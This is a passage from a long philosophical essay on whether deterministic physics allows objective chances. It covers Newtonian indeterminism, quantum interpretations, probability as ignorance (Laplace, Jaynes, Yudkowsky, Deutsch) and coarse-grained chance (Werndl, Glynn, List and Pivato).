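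Malament's answer to whether Newtonian mechanics is deterministic is "It depends", because it is unclear what counts as a Newtonian system. This is also unclear in examples without strange surfaces. In 1988 Jeff Xia proved that five particles, acting on one another only by gravity, can fly off to infinity in a finite time. In reverse, a universe that is empty at one moment contains five particles afterwards. This violates determinism only if the number of particles in a system can change, and physicists usually assume it cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simpler case, in which three identical point particles collide at the same instant from directions 120 degrees apart. Newton's laws do not determine the directions in which they bounce away.

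Norton's dome shows that Newton's three laws alone do not guarantee a unique future. But this and similar examples all need special conditions, such as infinite curvature, unlimited speeds or perfectly simultaneous collisions, and a coin spinning through the air under gravity meets none of them. The coin's motion is deterministic in the usual Newtonian model, so the zero-or-one argument still has to be answered for coin tosses.

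### Quantities with finitely many digits

The physicists Nicolas Gisin and Flavio Del Santo have proposed a form of indeterminism that would apply to ordinary systems too. Classical physics describes a position by a real number, which generally has infinitely many digits that follow no pattern. Gisin and Del Santo argue that an exact position would therefore contain infinite information, and that a finite region of space cannot hold that much. In their version of classical physics, only the leading digits of a quantity are definite at any time. Later digits have only tendencies to take one value or another, and become definite as time passes.

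In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow quickly, so even very late digits of that state can affect the outcome. One example starts with a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, and at each step doubles it and drops the whole-number part. This moves every digit one place to the left, so 0.1011 becomes 0.011. Whether the number is above or below one half after 20 steps depends on its 21st digit at the start. If the starting number is an exact real number, that digit already has a value, so the outcome is fixed. If only the first ten digits are definite, the outcome is open, and it can have a chance of one half that does not depend on anyone's ignorance. Vanpoucke and Wenmackers describe the more usual view, on which a chaotic system has an exact state from the beginning and its later behaviour reveals details that were too small to measure at first.

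The main objection is that this proposal changes the theory. The usual definition of determinism assumes that the state of the world is perfectly sharp, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry. Newton's mechanics also takes an exact state as its input. Gisin and Del Santo drop that assumption and must add an account of when and how the later digits become definite, because Newton's equations do not contain one. They reply that no measurement yields infinitely many digits, so experiments support exact real numbers no better than numbers with finitely many digits. This is a fair point against treating the success of classical physics as evidence that the world is deterministic, especially since deterministic and random descriptions can agree at limited precision. But it does not show that the standard theory is indeterministic.

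### Chance and determinism in quantum theory

The central equation of quantum mechanics, the Schrödinger equation, is deterministic, although people often assume that quantum mechanics settled the matter by replacing classical physics with laws of chance. The equation describes how a system's wave function changes over time. The wave function gives each possible configuration of the system a number called an amplitude, and by Born's rule the probability of finding a given configuration is the squared size of its amplitude. Physicists have confirmed these probabilities with great precision, but they disagree about where the probabilities come from.

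In collapse theories, the laws are chancy. In the textbook version, a measurement interrupts the Schrödinger equation and makes the wave function jump to one of the possible results, with probabilities given by Born's rule. Critics object that "measurement" is too vague for a basic law. In 1986 Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed that collapses happen spontaneously, without an observer. Each particle has a tiny chance of collapsing each second, and an object the size of a coin contains so many particles that some collapse almost at once. Two worlds could then share their laws and their entire past and still differ tomorrow, so even a chance incompatibilist can accept these probabilities as chances. But there is no direct experimental evidence for collapse, as Ridley (2025) notes in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*.

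Bohmian mechanics, which David Bohm published in 1952, is deterministic. Particles always have exact positions, and the guidance equation uses the wave function to determine how they move. The probabilities come from an extra postulate about where the particles start. In Emery's example, a particle is somewhere in a region, and its wave function is symmetric about a line through the middle. The postulate gives the particle a probability of 1/2 of starting above the line. If the probabilities match the squared wave function at one time, the theory's equations keep them matched at all later times, so the theory reproduces Born's rule. Bohmian mechanics therefore raises the same question as the clock, which is whether a probability distribution over starting positions can give chances when each particle has only one starting position. David Wallace argues that extensions of Bohmian mechanics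 cannot yet replace the quantum field theories of modern particle physics, and John Bell's extension makes the laws random.

The many-worlds theory, which Hugh Everett introduced in 1957, keeps the Schrödinger equation and adds neither collapses nor particles with exact positions. When someone measures a particle, the wave function splits into branches, and each possible result occurs on one of them, along with a version of the observer who sees it. The theory is deterministic, but every possible result seems to have probability one, rather than one result having probability one and the rest zero. Ridley calls this the incoherence problem. There is also a quantitative problem, because if a measurement has two results with squared amplitudes of 1/3 and 2/3, and both happen, it is unclear why anyone should expect the second more strongly than the first. David Deutsch and Wallace answer with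 an argument about how a rational agent would make decisions in such a universe. Others appeal to self-locating uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which branch one is on. An observer who has made a measurement but not yet looked at the result may know everything about the wave function and still have this uncertainty.

Ridley thinks that recent accounts of this kind are vulnerable because they already rely on probability theory, and tries to ground the probabilities in the structure of the wave function. Ridley's worlds are more like whole histories than momentary states, and the uncertainty is about which of them one belongs to. Using a version of quantum mechanics that treats both directions of time alike, Ridley looks for the mathematical form of Born's rule as a recurring pattern in the wave function, then spreads degrees of belief over the part of the wave function that the pattern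 occupies. If this works, the probabilities come from the physics, not from an additional postulate. But they are still degrees of belief about one's own place in a deterministic world, so they are not chances in Emery's sense. A critic could also ask why a rational person's beliefs should follow that pattern, since the Schrödinger equation doesn't determine what anyone ought to believe.

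## Probability as a measure of ignorance

The oldest reply to the zero-or-one argument accepts that the state of the world fixes how a coin will land, but holds that "one half" describes what somebody knows about the coin. Laplace, who imagined an intelligence for which nothing would be uncertain, took this view of probability. He wrote that a single molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's orbit, and that the only difference between them "is that which comes from our ignorance". One of his examples was the comet of 1456, which terrified Europe because people took it for a sign of heaven's anger. Edmond Halley later recognised the same comet in the records of 1531, 1607 and 1682 and predicted that it would return around the start of 1759, which it did. The comet's motion was just as regular in 1456, although nobody understood it then.

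For Laplace, probability depends partly on ignorance and partly on knowledge. Someone who throws a die knows that one of six faces will land on top and has no reason to favour any. Laplace's rule is to split the situation into cases about which one is equally undecided, count those in which the event happens, and divide by the total. An even number comes up in three cases out of six, so its probability is 1/2. The six cases are possible only as far as the thrower knows. Bricmont (2019) points out in *Probabilistic Explanations and the Derivation of Macroscopic Laws* that for Laplace's intelligence the only possible outcome is the actual one, so every probability is zero or one.

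### From equal cases to evidence

Laplace's rule needs a list of cases, and there is often more than one way to draw up the list. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and nobody knows anything else about them. If all lengths are equally probable, the probability that a cube's side is shorter than half a metre is 1/2. But if all volumes are equally probable, the probability is 1/8, because a half-metre cube has a volume of one eighth of a cubic metre. Ignorance alone does not determine whether to spread the probability evenly over lengths or over volumes.

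The physicist E. T. Jaynes developed Laplace's idea into a general method. His rule of maximum entropy selects, from all the probability distributions that agree with the available information, the one with the largest value of

S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the possible outcomes. This quantity, the Shannon entropy, is larger for more evenly spread distributions. For a coin it is 0.69 if heads and tails have equal probabilities, and 0.33 if one of them has a probability of 0.9. Someone with no information that favours either face should therefore choose one half. If someone knows that a die's throws average 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, the rule gives a one a probability of about 5% and a six about 35%. It does not solve the problem of the cubes, because one must still decide which set of possible states to start from.

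Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, argues that probabilities are logical inferences from information and need not correspond to any physical influence. One of his arguments concerns inferences about the past. Suppose a Geiger counter clicks at a constant average rate, clicks in one minute have no effect on clicks in another, and the counter clicked ten times in the last two minutes. Whatever the rate, each click is equally likely to have come in either minute, so the probability that exactly five came in the first is 252/1,024, or about 25%. The number of clicks in the first minute is already settled, and the later clicks could not have influenced it, but 25% is still the right conclusion to draw from the total.

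Jaynes uses the term "mind projection fallacy" for mistaking one's own thoughts for properties of nature. One version is to conclude that an event has no cause because one does not know the cause. Jaynes points out that one could write a hundred computer programs that calculate the time of each event from the times of earlier ones, using complicated but fixed rules, and still produce the statistics of random events. Someone who did not know the rule would have almost no chance of discovering it by collecting more data. Data that look random therefore prove neither that a process is chancy nor that it follows a hidden rule, and physicists can still propose chancy laws, such as the spontaneous collapses of quantum theory, as hypotheses.

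Basing probability on information still limits which numbers people can choose. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls in *Probability is Subjectively Objective* that Jaynes believed there was only one correct starting distribution for a given state of partial information. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti allowed any degrees of belief that are consistent with one another. Bricmont sides with Jaynes and takes "subjective" to mean only that no true probabilities exist out in the world.

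### One coin and several probabilities

Yudkowsky popularised Jaynes's view in *Probability is in the Mind*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. In his example, someone tosses a coin that they know is biased, without knowing which way or how strongly, and covers it before looking. People who define probability as a long-run frequency have to say that the probability of heads is not one half, because the coin is biased. Yudkowsky says that it is one half for the person who tossed the coin, because nothing they know favours heads over tails.

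Suppose Ana's friend Ben lifts her hand, sees heads and covers the coin again without telling her. The probability of heads is now practically one for Ben and still one half for Ana. The result is already settled, but both probabilities are correct because each fits the evidence that person has. Ana can reasonably bet on tails at even odds with a stranger who hasn't seen the coin either, but she should refuse the same bet with Ben. If she knows he has looked, his willingness to bet on heads is evidence of heads.

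Other evidence would give probabilities between Ana's and Ben's. Yudkowsky imagines a robot with very sharp eyes and a good grasp of physics that watches a coin-tossing machine and predicts the results with 90% accuracy. The face it predicts has a probability of 0.9 for the robot and 0.5 for human spectators, and Yudkowsky denies that either number is the real one. Höltgen recounts a real case from the 1960s, when Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon developed a device that helped them predict roulette results and used it successfully in casinos.

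Yudkowsky also gives a puzzle in which someone draws two cards from a set of four: the ace of spades, the ace of hearts, the two of spades and the two of hearts. There are six possible pairs. If this person truthfully answers "yes" to "Do you have at least one ace?", that rules out only the pair of twos, so the probability of two aces is 1/5. If they instead answer "yes" to "Do you have the ace of spades?", three pairs remain, and the probability is 1/3. Someone holding both aces would answer "yes" to either question, so neither 1/5 nor 1/3 can be a property of the cards.

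Even if probability depends on information, nearly everyone gives an ordinary coin a one-half chance of landing heads. *Honesty in Inference*, an American Scientist review of Jaynes's book on probability, suggests a reason, which it credits to the mathematician Émile Borel. Many different microscopic arrangements lead to heads. Learning something irrelevant, such as the phase of the moon, may change which arrangements these are, but hardly changes their total probability. Gamblers with different information therefore arrive at the same number and easily come to think that it is a property of the coin.

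### Counterfeit chance and epistemic chance

Lewis recognised that determinists need some meaning for the statement that a coin is fair. In his 1986 postscript, he offered them a substitute called counterfeit chance. The counterfeit chance of heads is the credence that a reasonable person would have after learning all the facts that people could feasibly discover before the toss, and nothing more. These facts include the coin's shape and past record, but not its exact spin.

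A counterfeit chance differs from an ordinary degree of belief because it depends on what people can feasibly find out, not on what one person happens to know. Ana could have discovered her coin's bias by tossing it many times, so the counterfeit chance of heads might be 0.6 even though her own probability is one half. If everyone had Yudkowsky's robot, the counterfeit chance of heads on most tosses would be 0.9 or 0.1. Because the standard of feasibility is vague, Lewis thought counterfeit chances did not belong in fundamental physics, although they were good enough for gamblers.

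Schaffer's epistemic chances are a similar concession. According to Bradley, Aidan Lyon accepts that they are not chances but insists that they are objective. Lewis's substitute is objective in a limited sense, because what a given body of information supports is not a matter of taste. Lyon's claim seems to also require that the world itself makes certain information the right information to use.

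### Why careful believers avoid zero and one

If the chance of every event is zero or one, it might seem best to have credences of zero and one too. Yudkowsky argues for the opposite in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*. His argument concerns how evidence changes beliefs, which Bayes' rule describes. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

Updating a probability on new evidence is simpler with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

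In Yudkowsky's example, a bell has a 20% probability of ringing if a die shows a one and a 10% probability if it shows anything else. Before the throw, the odds of a one are 1 to 5. If the bell rings, the likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 5. The probability of a one rises from 1/6, or about 17%, to 2/7, or about 29%.

If the listener had instead started by giving a one a probability of zero, the odds would be 0, and 2 times 0 is still 0. Even if the bell were a million times more likely to ring after a one, the listener would still believe a one was impossible. A starting probability of one can never fall, because the claim's denial then has probability zero and no evidence can raise it. And if the listener had given zero probability to the bell ringing at all, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero once it rang.

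Yudkowsky also uses a logarithmic scale for odds, on which evidence adds instead of multiplying. A claim with a probability of 0.0001 is at about −40 decibels. Evidence that is 100 times more probable if the claim is true adds 20 decibels, which brings the claim to −20 decibels, or a probability of about 0.01. On this scale, 0.9999 and 0.99999 are 10 decibels apart, while 0.502 and 0.503 are less than 0.02 apart. Zero and one are infinitely far away, so reaching them would take infinitely strong evidence. Ben's evidence is not infinitely strong, because he may have misread the coin, so he should be extremely confident of heads but not certain.

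A ban on probabilities of zero and one cannot cover every case. The usual axioms give probability one to "the coin shows heads or it does not", and Yudkowsky admits that without a probability of one, mathematicians would have to find new proofs for many theorems. If the clock hand is equally likely to be anywhere on the dial, each exact position has probability zero. Many statisticians prefer a milder version called Cromwell's rule, which reserves zero and one for statements that are logically false or true.

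This advice is about belief, so a chance incompatibilist can give it too.

### Whether ignorance can explain anything

Scientists use probabilities to explain why about half of a long series of coin tosses land heads, and why a gas spreads through a room. If probabilities only measure what people know, these explanations seem to treat human ignorance as a cause. Karl Popper thought it absurd to believe that pennies fall randomly because we don't know their starting conditions, and that they would fall differently if we knew them. David Albert later asked how our ignorance of particles could possibly help to make milk dissolve in coffee.

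Bricmont replies that the laws and the starting states make things happen, and that probability tells us what to expect when we know only part of the starting state. On his account, we have explained a result if our partial knowledge of the past would have led us to predict it. About 99.9% of the possible sequences of a thousand coin tosses contain between 450 and 550 heads, so someone with no reason to favour any particular sequence should expect a total in that range. If the total is 900, they should look for a cause, such as a biased coin.

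He also describes a model by the mathematician Mark Kac in which a deterministic rule produces an even mixture. Equally spaced points around a circle each hold one particle, which has a plus or a minus sign. Some of the gaps between the points are marked. At each step, all the particles move one place clockwise, and those that cross a marked gap change sign. Running the rule anticlockwise restores the original arrangement.

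Suppose that one gap in ten is marked and that every particle starts with a plus sign. For most arrangements of the marks on a large circle, the number of pluses minus the number of minuses, divided by the number of particles, is close to

(1 − 2 × 0.1)^t = 0.8^t

after t steps. About 90% of the signs are plus after one step, 55% after ten and 51% after twenty. Some arrangements behave differently. If every second gap is marked, all the signs are minus after two steps and plus again after four, and this cycle repeats for ever. But on larger and larger circles, the exceptions make up a smaller and smaller share of the arrangements. The rule and the positions of the marks produce the even mixture, and ignorance matters only because someone who does not know where the marks are has to reason about most arrangements instead of the actual one.

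This is a good answer to the charge that the account makes ignorance a cause, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. "Most arrangements" in Kac's model means most by simple counting, but a gas has infinitely many possible exact states, so "most" depends on a measure. Bricmont admits that one can invent measures that give the exceptional states more weight. He defends the ordinary measure, volume in phase space, because it is the most symmetrical and stays the same when the coordinates are shifted or rotated. That gives people a reason to expect ordinary starting states, but it does not explain why such states keep occurring. Someone who thinks probability measures ignorance can accept this regularity as a brute fact. Chance compatibilists can reply that objective probabilities are supposed to account for it.

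*A unified interpretation of probability* (Vervoort, 2026) revives Richard von Mises's view that a probability is the relative frequency of a result in a long series of trials. According to Vervoort, only events that people repeat, or could repeat, in similar conditions have numerical probabilities, and their frequencies must stabilize as the number of trials grows. Scientists check every predicted probability by measuring such frequencies. Deterministic systems are the special case in which the probabilities are 0 or 1.

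The frequency of heads in repeated coin tosses depends on what counts as similar conditions. If a machine repeated a toss with exactly the same speed, spin and air currents, the coin would always land the same way, and the frequency of heads would be zero or one. If the only condition is that a person tosses the coin, the frequency settles near one half. Vervoort thinks that carefully specifying the conditions, including how each trial begins and how one observes its result, can make this dependence objective. He also thinks Jaynes's approach can be unified with the frequency view. For him, why frequencies settle down at all remains one of the most intriguing questions in science and philosophy.

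Höltgen, by contrast, treats every probability as the output of a model, including medical risks. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on data about women with the same genetic mutation. Doctors who grouped patients differently could have given her another number. On this view, ignorance alone is never enough to fix a probability, because someone has to choose what to take into account. The cube factory fits this view, since the answer there depended on whether one spread the probability over lengths or volumes.

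### Deutsch's rejection of probability

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that probability is neither a feature of the physical world nor a measure of rational belief. He argues against each view separately in *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory* (2016).

A theory may give a result a probability of 0.3, but nothing follows from this about what will happen. In ten trials, the result could occur once or nine times. Its frequency might have to be 0.3 in an infinite series of experiments, but no such series occurs. Saying that the frequency will be close to 0.3 in a typical long series does not help, because "typical" is also a probabilistic term. In practice, scientists add the rule that observed frequencies count against a theory if they differ significantly from its probabilities. Deutsch objects that this rule is about how scientists should respond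 to results, not about nature, so it cannot give the theory physical content.

Deutsch argues against degrees of belief, saying that science advances by proposing explanations and finding their flaws, not by making theories more probable. He defines expectation without numbers, so that we should expect a result under a theory if the theory would become problematic without that result. Deutsch thinks juries work the same way. Jurors should ask whether any good explanation of the evidence clears the defendant, and when they disagree about reasonable doubt, they are not disagreeing about the size of a probability.

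Deutsch also rejects the idea that probability measures ignorance. We do not know the exact state of the gas in a flame, but this has nothing to do with why the flame warms us. We expect it to warm us because we know that a state in which it failed to do so would contain a regularity that itself needed explaining. Bricmont could accept most of this, since he too thinks that the flame's state and the laws governing it explain the warmth. He would still call the expectation of warmth a probability close to one.

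Deutsch accepts gamblers' calculations. Players cannot control their muscles precisely enough to choose how dice land, so their best strategy is the same as it would be if a random number generator replaced the dice. Treating dice as random is a useful idealisation because there is a good explanation of why it makes no difference to the game. It is less clear how Deutsch can account for the case of Ana, who knows only that her coin is biased. One half is the right probability for her only because she lacks information, and Deutsch holds that random numbers cannot represent ignorance.

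In quantum physics, Deutsch replaces probability with the decision argument that he and David Wallace developed for the many-worlds theory. The argument concerns how a rational gambler who knows the theory, but uses no probabilities, would bet on a measurement. Suppose two results have equal amplitudes and one of them pays a prize. Switching the prize to the other result leaves an equivalent situation, so the gambler should value the two bets equally. Now suppose the squared amplitudes are 1/3 and 2/3, and the second result pays. A further measurement can divide the second result's branch into two, each with the same amplitude as the first branch. Two of the three equal branches then pay the prize, so the gambler should bet as if the second result had a probability of 2/3. The full argument needs several axioms of rational choice, none of which involves probability.

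*Constructor Theory of Probability* (Marletto, 2016) extends this argument to a wider class of theories. Constructor theory, which Deutsch proposed, expresses the laws of physics as statements about which transformations, or tasks, are possible or impossible. A task is possible if some device could perform it as accurately and reliably as one likes, short of perfection, and still be able to perform it again. An outcome can therefore have a probability above zero even if producing it is not a possible task. Dice players sometimes roll a seven, for example, but no device can do so reliably within the rules. A possible task may also never be performed, because nobody builds the device. Marletto derives the unpredictability of quantum measurements from the impossibility of copying certain states, and shows that most premises of the decision argument follow from physical principles instead of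 assumptions about rationality.

Critics doubt that experiments can test a theory in which every result occurs. Adrian Kent argues that the amplitudes in the many-worlds theory make no difference to what any observer experiences, so the theory predicts only that each observer will see one of the possible results. Deutsch replies that experiments could refute even a theory that predicts no more than this. If a rival theory predicts one particular result, and that result occurs in trial after trial, the repetition does not contradict the theory that everything happens, but only the rival explains it. Deutsch adds that the decision argument makes the many-worlds theory much easier to test than a theory that says only that everything happens. If two gamblers who accept different theories bet against each other, the theory of the one who loses heavily becomes problematic. Some observers, on unlucky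 branches, will reject the true theory. Deutsch accepts this because he thinks that no scientific method can guarantee the truth.

This reply works best when the results are strikingly regular. If a coin lands heads 560 times in 1,000 tosses, scientists have good reason to doubt that it is fair, but 510 heads would give them little reason. The usual justification is that a fair coin is much less likely to land heads 560 times than 510 times. In quantum theory, Deutsch can use the decision argument to draw this distinction, because the amplitudes determine how a rational gambler bets. Newton's mechanics has no amplitudes, so the argument does not apply to a coin that obeys Newton's laws alone. Deutsch mentions a suggestion by Andreas Albrecht and Daniel Phillips that all the apparently random phenomena known to physics are really quantum. If they are right, the argument could cover coin tosses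 too.

Deutsch believes that the laws of physics are deterministic, but his position does not support the claim that only probabilities of zero and one make sense. If fundamental physics contains no probabilities, it does not assign a probability of one to determined events or zero to excluded events.

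## Chance at a coarser level of description

According to the theories treated most favourably in Bradley's survey, a coin toss can be determined at the level of particles and chancy at the level of coins, so "one half" doesn't only measure ignorance. Moving from the finer description to the rougher one is an example of coarse-graining, which means grouping many exact states into one cell and describing the system only by its cell. If these theories are right, coins, genes and the weather can have chances between zero and one even if particles have none.

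### A deterministic rule with a random record

The doubling rule from the discussion of Gisin and Del Santo's proposal shows how this could work. It turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 2x without the whole-number part, so each number has exactly one successor and the rule is deterministic. Starting from 0.3, it gives

0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, and so on.

Suppose an observer can record only whether each number is below one half (L) or not (R). The record of these six numbers is L, R, L, L, R, R.

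The first letter, L, means that x is below 1/2. The second, R, means that 2x is at least 1/2, so x is at least 1/4. The third letter will be L if x is between 1/4 and 3/8, and R if x is between 3/8 and 1/2. These two ranges have the same length, so if starting ranges of equal length were equally probable, L and R are now equally probable for an observer who has seen only the two letters. But someone who knows that x is 0.3 can work out that the third number is 0.2 and the third letter is L.

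A longer record doesn't help the observer predict the next letter. Each letter halves the range in which x can lie, and half of the remaining range always leads to L next and half to R. After ten letters, the observer knows x to within about a thousandth, but the eleventh letter is as uncertain as the first. All records of the same length come from equally long ranges of x, so the letters have exactly the same probabilities as a series of fair coin tosses.

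A more detailed record only postpones the uncertainty. If the observer divides the line into 1,024 equal cells and records the cell of each number, every entry determines the present letter and the next nine. But doubling stretches each cell over two cells, so the next entry can still be either of two cells, each with probability 1/2. List and Pivato use a closely related rule and find that any finite division of the line gives rise to chances between zero and one.

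The doubling rule is deterministic only forwards, since 0.3 and 0.8 both lead to 0.6, but the result doesn't depend on this. *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts* (2025) discusses the baker's map, a related rule that is deterministic in both directions. Coarse-graining it also gives a random process, because a cell does not determine a unique exact state before or after it.

### Random and deterministic models with the same predictions

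Werndl, in *Determinism and Indeterminism*, calls a deterministic model and a random model observationally equivalent if they give the same predictions about what observers can record. The models must allow the same recorded values and agree on the probability of every sequence of those values. The doubling rule, with its L/R record, is equivalent in this sense to a series of fair coin tosses. In general, treating a deterministic model's recorded values and their probabilities as a separate model gives an equivalent random one. This is worth doing because, for many systems, the probabilities are not all zero or one.

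Werndl's example is a toy model of the temperature in London that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used. If today's temperature is m, on a scale from 0 to 30 degrees, tomorrow's is 4m(1 − m/30). If a thermometer shows only which of eight suitably chosen bands the temperature is in, each band has two possible successors, each with probability 1/2. For example, a temperature between about 9.3 and 15 degrees is followed by one between 25.6 and 28.9 degrees or one between 28.9 and 30. A random process that chooses between the two bands by tossing a fair coin gives exactly the same predictions, so nobody could tell from the thermometer's record alone whether the temperatures were produced by the formula or by coin tosses.

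Better instruments would not reveal the difference for this formula and several other deterministic models. However precise the instrument, there is a random model whose values always match the deterministic ones to within the instrument's margin of error. Many systems that obey Newton's laws also have random models that match them as closely as one likes, except in cases with a tiny total probability. Kolmogorov had hoped to distinguish deterministic from random models by measuring how much new information a process produces, but mathematicians found that many Newtonian systems produce it at a steady rate, as random processes do.

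Patrick Suppes concluded that evidence cannot decide between deterministic and random models that are observationally equivalent. Werndl disagrees. She argues that if people can always make finer observations, they should prefer the deterministic model, because only it has further detail to find. If they discovered that nothing exists below the coarser level, they should prefer the random one. Where current instruments cannot distinguish the models, Werndl appeals to indirect evidence. Observations of planets support Galileo's law of falling bodies because Newton's mechanics connects the two. A deterministic model derived from Newton's mechanics gains support in the same way from the theory's other successes, while a random model made by coarse-graining it does not. *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts* argues more cautiously that deriving a random process from a deterministic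 model does not show that the deterministic detail is real beyond the precision at which anyone has tested it.

Observational equivalence makes it hard to claim that ordinary probabilities need chancy physics, though it does not prove that the probabilities in the random model are chances. Handfield and Wilson (2014), in *Chance and Context*, point out that if ordinary probabilities did need chancy physics, the success of probability in the higher-level sciences would be strong evidence that fundamental physics is indeterministic. But observing games of chance, for example, could not settle the interpretation of quantum mechanics.

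### Mendel's ratios

Glynn's case for chances under determinism starts from the probabilistic laws of sciences such as genetics. Suppose two pea plants, Jim and Jill, each carry one gene variant for round peas and one for wrinkled, plus one for yellow and one for green. Round and yellow are dominant, so a plant has wrinkled or green peas only if it inherits that variant from both parents. By Gregor Mendel's laws, each parent passes on either of its two variants with probability 1/2, independently for shape and colour. Their offspring, Tom, therefore has a 3/4 probability of having round peas and a 1/4 probability of having green ones. The probability that Tom's peas are both round and green is 3/4 × 1/4, or 0.1875.

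Mendel's laws do not require particles to behave randomly, so they could hold in a world where particles obey Newton's laws. Glynn argues that Mendel's laws are real laws because they predict and explain results and support conclusions about crosses that nobody made, and because experiments confirm them, beginning with Mendel's own crossings of 29,000 plants. If they are real laws, the probabilities that follow from them are chances.

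In a Newtonian world, however, the exact state of Jim and Jill and everything around them already fixes the colour and shape of Tom's peas. Newton's laws therefore give round green peas a chance of zero or one, while Mendel's laws give them a chance of 0.1875. Glynn resolves this by making chance relative to a level of description as well as to a time. Lewis's labyrinth walker can, without contradiction, have a 42% chance at 11:00 of reaching the centre and a 26% chance at 11:30. Similarly, Tom can have one chance of round green peas at the level of genes and another at the level of particles.

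This also gives Glynn a reply to Schaffer's claim that the fundamental laws and the exact initial state of the universe make a maximally informative system. A cross between two plants like Jim and Jill can consist of countless different arrangements of particles. The fundamental laws determine what each arrangement leads to but not how probable it is, so they give no chance of round green peas for crosses of this kind in general. Schaffer's system does entail every cross that ever happens and its result, and so also the proportion that produce round green peas. It lacks only a chance for crosses that never happen.

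Schaffer's links from chance to law, credence and possibility all refer to the whole past and all the laws. Glynn amends each of them by admitting only the laws of the relevant level:

- Law: the past and the laws of a level together entail the chances at that level.
- Credence: someone who knows only the past and the laws of a level should believe in an event to the degree of its chance at that level.
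- Possibility: an event with a positive chance at a level happens in some world with the same past and the same laws of that level.

Newton's laws are not laws of genetics, so round green peas can be possible in the amended sense even if Newton's laws rule them out. Glynn supports the amended principle with another example, in which the laws of particles are chancy but Tom could fail to have round green peas only through an absurdly improbable quantum event. The genetic chance of this failure is 0.8125. Schaffer's principle allows this chance only because the quantum event is possible, so the chance would have to drop to zero if the event became strictly impossible. It is hard to believe that anything in genetics depends on such an event.

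Glynn's principles still refer to the entire past, including the position of every particle. In a note, Glynn recognises that this may cause trouble on theories like Lewis's, in which the laws depend on what happens, because someone who knew the entire past would learn something about the laws of other levels too. Glynn suggests restricting the past to facts of the relevant level.

### The same large-scale past

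In place of Schaffer's possibility principle, Emery considers one on which any event with a positive chance at a given time happens in some world with the same laws and the same large-scale history up to that time. The main change is the restriction to large-scale history.

Emery's example is an ice cube in a glass of lukewarm water. Newton's laws allow a few exact arrangements of the molecules from which the ice grows while the water around it boils. Worlds with the same laws and the same large-scale past can therefore differ in whether the ice melts, and the chance of melting can be very high but less than one. Emery still accepts Schaffer's principle for chances relative to the exact state, and applies the amended principle to chances relative to large-scale facts.

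An incompatibilist needs a reason to accept chances based on the exact past but not chances based on the large-scale past. The obvious reason is that the large-scale past leaves out some facts. Emery replies that the exact past does too, because it does not include the future. According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which distant events are past and which are future, so it makes little sense to say that only the past and present exist. If the future is as real as the past, someone who wants to hold every fact fixed must include it. Then every event has a chance of zero or one, even if the laws are chancy.

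An incompatibilist could answer that the exact past matters because it contains all the possible causes of an event. Emery doubts that the actual causes always include microscopic facts. The lukewarm water made the ice melt, and it would still have done so if one molecule had moved slightly faster. Emery recognises that someone who believes all causation happens among particles can resist this example. Another possible reason is that we have access to the past but not to the future, but this does not favour the exact past over the large-scale one, because nobody has access to the exact position and speed of every molecule in a glass of water.

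### Records that branch

List and Pivato change the description of the whole system, including its past, its possible futures and the events that have probabilities. A history gives the system's state at every time, and they represent the system by the set of histories that its laws allow. The doubling rule allows one history for each starting number. The history from 0.3 begins 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, and the history from 0.4 begins 0.4, 0.8, 0.6. These two histories never have the same number at the same step.

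If we replace every number with its letter, the two histories become L, R, L and L, R, R, which agree for two steps and then differ. Any beginning in the set of records can continue with L or R, although each exact history has only one continuation from any point. The system is therefore indeterministic when described in letters, even though it is deterministic when described in numbers.

List and Pivato accept five of Schaffer's six links between chance and other ideas, and replace the one about causation with a version of Glynn's rule that causes raise the chances of their effects. They apply all six separately to each level, using only the histories and events of that level. Only chances of zero and one satisfy the links at the level of the numbers, but a chance of 1/2 for L satisfies them all at the level of the letters. Even the complete past is admissible evidence for this chance, because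 the complete past at this level is just the record so far.

List and Pivato's test for ignorance, which the recorded football match illustrated, also applies at each level of description. A probability reflects ignorance if complete information about the past at the same level would make it zero or one. Before a gambler throws two dice, the probability of a double one is 1/36, and learning every earlier result would not change it. If the gambler has already thrown the dice behind a screen, the spectators' probability is still 1/36, but complete information about the past would now include the result and make the probability zero or one. Similarly, a weather forecaster may be uncertain about both tomorrow's weather and the present temperature at a place between two weather stations. A thermometer there would remove the second uncertainty, but no record of past weather would remove the first.

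List and Pivato (2015) point out in *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics and the philosophy of science* that indeterminism can also disappear at a coarser level. In *Emergent Chance*, they show that one can always construct a finer deterministic system beneath an indeterministic one. For example, the finer system could consist of a clock and a book that contains one complete history of the coarser system. The book never changes and the clock runs steadily, so nothing at this level is random. But to someone who sees only the entry for the present time, the history could continue in several ways, because different books may agree up to that page.

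One can also put an indeterministic system beneath a deterministic one by adding a hidden coin that lands at random and affects nothing else. Levels could therefore alternate between determinism and indeterminism for ever, and it would then make no sense to ask whether the world as a whole was deterministic. List and Pivato do not suggest that physics is like this. The constructions show only that determinism at one level does not entail determinism at the next.

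### Choosing what to ignore

The most natural objection is that choosing a level of description just means choosing what to ignore. Suppose the current number in the doubling rule is 0.2. Given only the L/R record, the chance that the next number is below one half is 1/2. If the observer records quarters of the line instead, the entry is "first quarter", and the chance is 1, because doubling any number below 1/4 gives a number below 1/2. The two cases differ only in how much detail the record contains.

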